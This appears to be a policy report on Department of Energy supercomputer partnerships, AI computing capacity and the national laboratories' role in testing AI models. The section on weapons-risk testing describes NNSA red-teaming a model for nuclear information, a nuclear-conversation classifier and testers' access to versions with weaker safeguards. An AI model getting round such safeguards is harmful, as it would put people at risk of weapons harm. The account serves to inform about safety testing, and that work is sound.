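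Argonne's two machines, Equinox and Solstice, involve Oracle and NVIDIA. Equinox is to have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs and Solstice 100,000. The planned successor to Aurora is a separate machine called Helios, which Argonne expected in 2028. Lockwood quotes the Solstice announcement as promising "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry", wording that doesn't specify how large each share will be.

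| | Lux | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Argonne |
| Who pays | DOE and AMD; split unclear | Government and industry; split unclear | Government and industry; split unclear |
| Who owns it | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who operates it | Oak Ridge | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who may use it | OLCF users; probably AMD, for a fee | Government and industry; shares unclear | Government and industry; shares unclear |
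| Status, December 2026 | On the Top500, in 14th place | Due in the first half of 2026; start unconfirmed | To follow Equinox; start unconfirmed |

### What the deals might mean for science

People at SC25 often discussed the partnerships, mostly in private. Lockwood found that even those responsible for building the machines were confused about them. He concluded that officials had made the deals outside the usual purchasing process and left the computing centres to work out what was possible. Oracle's exhibition booth was smaller than the year before. Companies choose their booth sizes a year ahead, so he took this as a hint that Oracle had not expected such a prominent role. European officials there were equally vague about how companies would help pay for Europe's own planned sites of 100,000 AI chips.

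Lockwood tried to work out the arrangement from another DOE plan to lease federal land for AI data centres. In spring 2025 the department had offered 110 acres at Argonne, with up to 1 gigawatt of power, and 100 acres at Oak Ridge, with up to 800 megawatts. El Capitan uses about 30 megawatts, so the Argonne site could power more than thirty machines the size of El Capitan.

He guessed that cloud companies would build and run commercial AI services on this land and give DOE some of the computing in return. A laboratory that had been spending $100 million a year on its own supercomputer might then spend that money on space, electricity and cooling for a cloud company's machine. He expected this to shift costs without lowering them, so he feared that the new partnerships would leave the older science machines short of money.

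His later findings about Lux do not fit that guess well. Oracle seems to have left the project, and AMD is apparently paying the laboratory for time, so at least some of the money moves in the opposite direction. DOE also kept Discovery on the traditional path. But Lux is small compared with Solstice, and a company with 100,000 GPUs at stake may want very different terms. DOE could settle much of the question by publishing the Solstice contract and the budgets for Discovery and Helios side by side.

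Lux appeared on the Top500 at SC26, which showed that it was working. A speed ranking doesn't show who owns a machine or how the partners divide it, and the conference seems to have brought little new on either point. Policy and partnerships were one of the three main themes in Lockwood's account of SC25, but none of the headings in his SC26 account is about them. He found that many computing centres had begun offering AI models to their users faster than he expected, often without a clear plan. A public AI service would need such a plan as well as fast machines.

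### How large DOE's machines are

DOE still seems to be near the top of the Top500, judging by the list released at SC26 on November 16, 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that had taken first place from El Capitan in June, kept it with 2.198 exaflops. DOE's El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora came next, followed by Germany's JUPITER. The United States had 163 systems on the list and China had 18. Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that Lux entered at number 14.

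Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history. In *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, Shilov (2026) links this to AI data centres buying up the hardware. If that is the cause, it supports Lockwood's point that scientific centres come second when chips are scarce.

The Top500 ranks computers on 64-bit arithmetic, which makes it a poor guide to AI computing. AI training mostly uses lower-precision arithmetic, which GPUs can do much faster. Another benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets a computer do most of the work at low precision and then correct the answer. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian trade report, gives El Capitan 16.7 exaflops on that test, about nine times its Top500 score. Aurora scores 11.6 exaflops and Frontier 11.4, the reverse of their order in the Top500.

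The gap is wider for newer AI chips. A Blackwell GPU of the B200 type can do about 40 trillion 64-bit operations a second and about 2,250 trillion in 16-bit. With 10,000 of them, Equinox would reach at most

10,000 × 40 trillion = 0.4 exaflops in 64-bit,

10,000 × 2,250 trillion = 22.5 exaflops in 16-bit.

It would therefore rank far below Frontier on the Top500 while having more than one and a half times Frontier's peak speed for AI.

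The big AI companies also have a practical reason to stay off the list. As ADMIN Magazine points out, running the benchmark could mean interrupting training on a model that will earn money. Lockwood estimated that the cluster that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 would have scored about 0.95 exaflops, nearly as much as Aurora.

Companies have since built much larger clusters. Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, had about 200,000 GPUs in 2025, mostly NVIDIA's H100, the generation before Blackwell. Its peak 64-bit performance was about 13 exaflops. According to The Next Platform (2025), all 500 ranked machines had a combined benchmark score of 22.16 exaflops in November 2025. Peak performance is always higher than a benchmark score, but Colossus, which was not on the list, was clearly comparable to a large part of it.

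| System | GPUs | 64-bit speed (exaflops) | 16-bit peak (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 37,632 | 1.35 | 14 |
| Aurora | 63,744 | 1.01 | 28 |
| El Capitan | 44,544 | 1.81 | 44 |
| Equinox, as planned | 10,000 | at most 0.4 | 23 |
| Solstice, as planned | 100,000 | at most 4 | 225 |
| Colossus, 2025 | about 200,000 | at most 13 | about 200 |

The 64-bit figures for DOE's three existing machines are Top500 scores, and the others are theoretical peaks. Most of the 16-bit figures are the number of GPUs multiplied by the manufacturer's peak for one chip. Aurora's comes from the peak implied by the AERIS team's results.

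Frontier and Aurora, the two exascale machines open to outside researchers, have a combined 16-bit peak of about 42 exaflops. Colossus had nearly five times as much in 2025, and companies have opened larger sites since. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Открытые системы. Frontier and Aurora also run simulations of physics, chemistry and climate much of the time, and any large AI project would displace that work.

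DOE's existing machines therefore cannot give the public as much computing power as a leading company has. They can still be very useful to a university group that needs a few hundred GPUs for a month and could never afford to buy them. Even the 7-billion-parameter AuroraGPT needed less than 1% of Aurora.

Solstice could change this, depending on how much of it DOE is allowed to use. With a tenth of the machine, DOE would gain the equivalent of another Equinox. With half, it would have more than two and a half times the AI computing power of Frontier and Aurora combined.

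## The national laboratories as places to test AI

DOE documents use "AI testbed" in two senses. One is a collection of new AI chips for researchers to try, like the one at Argonne, which includes machines from Cerebras and SambaNova. The other, which is the sense used here, is a facility for testing what AI models can do. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a testbed as a "facility or mechanism equipped for conducting rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". A few experts with a good set of questions could meet that definition without a supercomputer.

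The laboratories test whether models could help someone make a weapon and whether they are useful to scientists. These abilities overlap, since a model that is good at chemistry could help both a drug designer and someone making a chemical weapon.

### Testing for weapons risk

President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and section 4.1(b) gave the energy secretary 270 days to plan tools and testbeds for evaluating AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to test whether a model's answers could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats, nuclear proliferation, or threats to energy supplies and other critical infrastructure. They also had to work for the somewhat more capable models expected soon. The deadline was July 26, 2024, ten days after DOE published its FASST roadmap, which promised safe and trustworthy models. The order itself provided no money. The Senate bill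 meant to fund FASST cited the order's testing requirement in support of the programme.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had started testing before the deadline. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), its specialists had been red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail, in this case by getting it to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed that nobody had used such an advanced model in a top-secret environment before. The story came out three days before SC24 but had no evident link to the conference.

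In such a test, a specialist generally questions the model as a determined user might, then judges whether the answers are correct and whether they add anything to what is already easy to find. Companies also give government testers versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Testers learn little about a model's knowledge if it refuses every question. The specialist must also know the right answer, which for nuclear weapons is often classified. Even telling the company which answers were wrong could reveal classified information.

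Public accounts of NNSA's tests name the partners and the model but give no scores. The main published number, 96% accuracy in preliminary tests, is for a classifier, a safeguard program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it had worked on the classifier with NNSA and the laboratories and was already using it on real conversations. The accuracy figure combines missed dangers with false alarms, which have very different consequences. Very few people who ask about nuclear physics want a bomb, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce more false alarms than real detections.

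More of the method is public for chemistry. Argonne and Lawrence Livermore developed CHEMRISK, a set of multiple-choice and open questions about molecules and reactions. It focuses on two properties that chemists use to study explosives. A high score could mean either that a model is a capable research assistant or that it poses a greater risk.

### DOE's part after the 2023 order

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on January 20, 2025, which ended its instruction to build testbeds, but the testing continued. According to the Department of Energy's *AI*, a statement on its national security work, NNSA leads the testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk for the whole government. DOE also coordinates assessments of chemical, biological and other threats. The 2023 order was not the only basis for the work, because a national security memorandum that Biden signed in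 October 2024 had separately told DOE to develop nuclear and radiological tests.

The Genesis order is mainly about using AI. FedScoop described the platform as including AI agents capable of "design, evaluation, and automation". These agents are meant to assist with research, which is different from DOE testing them.

The government's main contact with AI companies is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In November 2024 NIST announced a task force to coordinate AI testing across the government, including for nuclear, chemical and biological risks. DOE and ten of its laboratories were founding members. The announcement came during the week of SC24, but NIST had timed it for a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco.

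In May 2026, CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had carried out more than 40 evaluations. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the new tests would take place in classified environments. DOE therefore seems to be the nuclear specialist in a process that Commerce runs. Even in chemistry, CAISI has other partners. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for judging chemical risk that it made with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). (The centre had by then added an S to its abbreviation.)

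DOE has a smaller visible role in the other pre-release scheme, which Trump created by executive order on June 2, 2026. It covers models' ability to hack computers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop its classified tests, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by September. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covered, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Any role for DOE's laboratories is not public.

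### Testing for scientific ability

Argonne has published much more about its tests of models as research assistants. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed as part of the AuroraGPT project. The method combines multiple-choice questions, open questions, long experiments with one expert, and large sessions in which many researchers work on problems of their own.

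| Test | Task | Grading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 4,425 multiple-choice questions, written by a model from 885 review articles | Answer key | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.0%, GPT-4o 80.4% |
| Climate | 752 multiple-choice questions, written by a model from UN climate reports | Answer key | GPT-4o 87%, Phi-4 54% |
| AI4S | 254 multiple-choice questions in five sciences | Answer key | Llama 3 70B 26%; guessing gives 20% |
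| SciCode | 80 programming problems from research, in 338 steps | Automatic tests of the code | At most 7.7% of whole problems solved |
| ALDbench | Open questions about growing very thin films of material | Seven experts with PhDs | GPT-4o averaged 3.7 out of 5 |
| Argonne session | 180 conversations about researchers' own problems | The researchers | 50% rated o1-preview's solutions strong or exceptional |

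The quality of the questions is uncertain. In writing and reviewing sessions for AI4S, 140 experts produced 980 questions with some help from models. The team accepted 254, and presents this acceptance rate of about 25% as evidence that good questions are hard to write. But reviewers had assessed only 317 by then, so about 80% of the assessed questions passed. Where several people reviewed the same question, they agreed on whether to accept it only 61% of the time. Llama's low score may therefore partly reflect flawed questions.

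In one of the long experiments, an expert asked models to reproduce a prize-winning 2024 design for saving copies of a large model during training with almost no delay. The expert graded each step from A to F against the work of a human researcher. Perplexity Pro, which searches the web, earned several As after it found the original paper, which is useful but different from inventing the design. GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key idea, while the later o1-preview, with added instructions about science, needed one. These experiments gave detailed results but were slow. The first three took about 20 hours of conversation and produced 250 pages of material.

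The session with 180 conversations took place at Argonne on November 1, 2024, about two weeks before SC24. Afterwards, 51% of the researchers compared o1-preview to a PhD student or postdoc, and 59% said that such models noticeably improved their productivity. Only 21% found o1-preview's solutions notably new. These opinions came after one day's use, and nobody measured how long the same work would have taken without the model. The team also used Llama 3.3 to assess o1-preview on 29 skills in 125 of the conversations. The ratings were high for knowledge and low for weighing evidence and designing experiments. Cappello and colleagues call this automated assessment a proof of concept that needs human checking, because language models tend to give overly generous ratings.

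In February 2025 the laboratories held a much larger session, the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam, with about 1,500 scientists. Lawrence Berkeley's organisers planned to record the questions, the answers and the scientists' analysis. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory promised a follow-up report in *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025). OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* reports more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts but gives no scores. One Pacific Northwest data scientist said the day "won over a lot of AI skeptics". Such enthusiasm helps explain why laboratories adopted the models, but it is weak evidence of how often the answers were right.

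A smaller event at Oak Ridge on May 1, 2025 produced a fuller record. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes how 14 teams spent a day using ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on problems in nuclear energy. The teams judged the results themselves. The models were good at summarising research and planning projects, and one team had a concept paper for a fusion model within hours. No team got code that was ready for real use. A team looking for materials for fusion reactors got a sensible ranking of known candidates but no truly new alloy. Other teams found wrong values and faulty citations in the models' answers.

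Some of these failures came mainly from limited access rather than the models' reasoning. Teams could not give the models restricted nuclear software or data, and some recent papers were behind paywalls. Tests inside a secure laboratory system could distinguish failures caused by a lack of access from those caused by a lack of ability, which is a good argument for testing at DOE.

The scores are now badly out of date. *Autonomous Science Bench* (October 2026) tests agents on whole research campaigns. In a campaign on nucleases, enzymes that cut DNA or RNA, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each succeeded in all three trials, at listed costs of about $57 and $31. Seven other models together succeeded in 2 of 21 trials. Argonne's method is less dated than its results because the team designed it to take new questions as models improve.

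None of the laboratory sessions were SC events. At SC26, the Harvard group's comparison of agents and people measured how agents behave on a shared supercomputer, which the laboratory sessions did not. DOE's computing centres are well placed to do more of this testing.

### What a tester needs

The case for DOE as a tester rests on its classified knowledge, secure sites, scientists and computers. Few tests need all of these.

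| Kind of test | Classified knowledge | Secure site | Subject experts | Supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chemical or biological risk | For some questions | For some questions | Yes | No |
| Scientific knowledge | No | No | To write and check questions | No |
| Research with large simulations | Rarely | For restricted software or data | Yes | Sometimes |

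The case for testing AI at DOE's laboratories is strongest for nuclear subjects, because hardly anyone else has the necessary knowledge. In other sciences, DOE's advantage is the number of experts it can bring together, although a large university could do something similar.

A question-and-answer test requires very little computing. Suppose that each of the 4,425 astronomy questions, with its answer, takes 500 tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, running the whole test on Llama 3.1 needs

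4,425 × 500 × 2 × (405 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Eight of Frontier's GPUs could do this in under two hours at a tenth of their peak speed. A model that writes out long reasoning might use 20 times as many tokens and take about a day and a half. In practice, Argonne used OpenAI's models through the company's online service, so it didn't need a large machine of its own.

The laboratories' computers matter when a model has to run inside a secure site. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for use by the three weapons laboratories. Testing whether an agent can plan and run a big simulation may also require a large machine.

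### Testing partners and customers

DOE buys from the companies whose models it tests and works with them on Genesis, although Stevens had argued that it could be a neutral source of expertise on AI. OpenAI supplied models for the AI Jam, helped to organise it, and published its own account of the day. Energy Secretary Wright attended with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and described AI as a race that the United States had to win. Court Corley, an organiser at Pacific Northwest, concluded that the country needed more partnerships between laboratories and companies. NNSA is in a similar position with Anthropic, because NNSA helped to build one of the safeguards that a full test of Claude would have to cover.

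DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that a June directive calls for deeper government partnerships with AI companies. A laboratory that depends on a company's models has a reason to avoid embarrassing that company, even if no tester ever changes a score.

Publication reduces the problem for tests of scientific ability. Argonne published its method, its grading instructions and some very poor results for well-known companies' models. Outsiders cannot check the nuclear tests in the same way. Some secrecy has an ordinary scientific purpose, since a model trained on the questions will score too well. Argonne suggested keeping about 70% of new AI4S questions private, though it could still publish the scores.

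The companies and the government reasonably reply that useful testing depends on cooperation. Anthropic argued, in a statement quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), that a private company would struggle to assess nuclear risk alone because the information is so sensitive. Cooperation also gives testers access to unreleased models and to versions with weaker safeguards. These are good reasons for NNSA to work with Anthropic, but not for ruling out checks by anyone else.

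In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that, in the hacking tests, the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors. Their staff could work with classified material, and they would not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu acknowledges that the extra step would take time and resources.

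Nearly all of DOE's laboratories are also federally funded research centres, so in principle they could do this job for other agencies, but their partnerships with AI companies weaken the claim to independence on which Liu's proposal rests. NNSA's own tests would need an outside assessor who knows about nuclear weapons, and few such people work outside DOE and its contractors. Los Alamos and Livermore could check each other's tests, as they already do with nuclear weapons assessments, although both have access to OpenAI's models through Venado.
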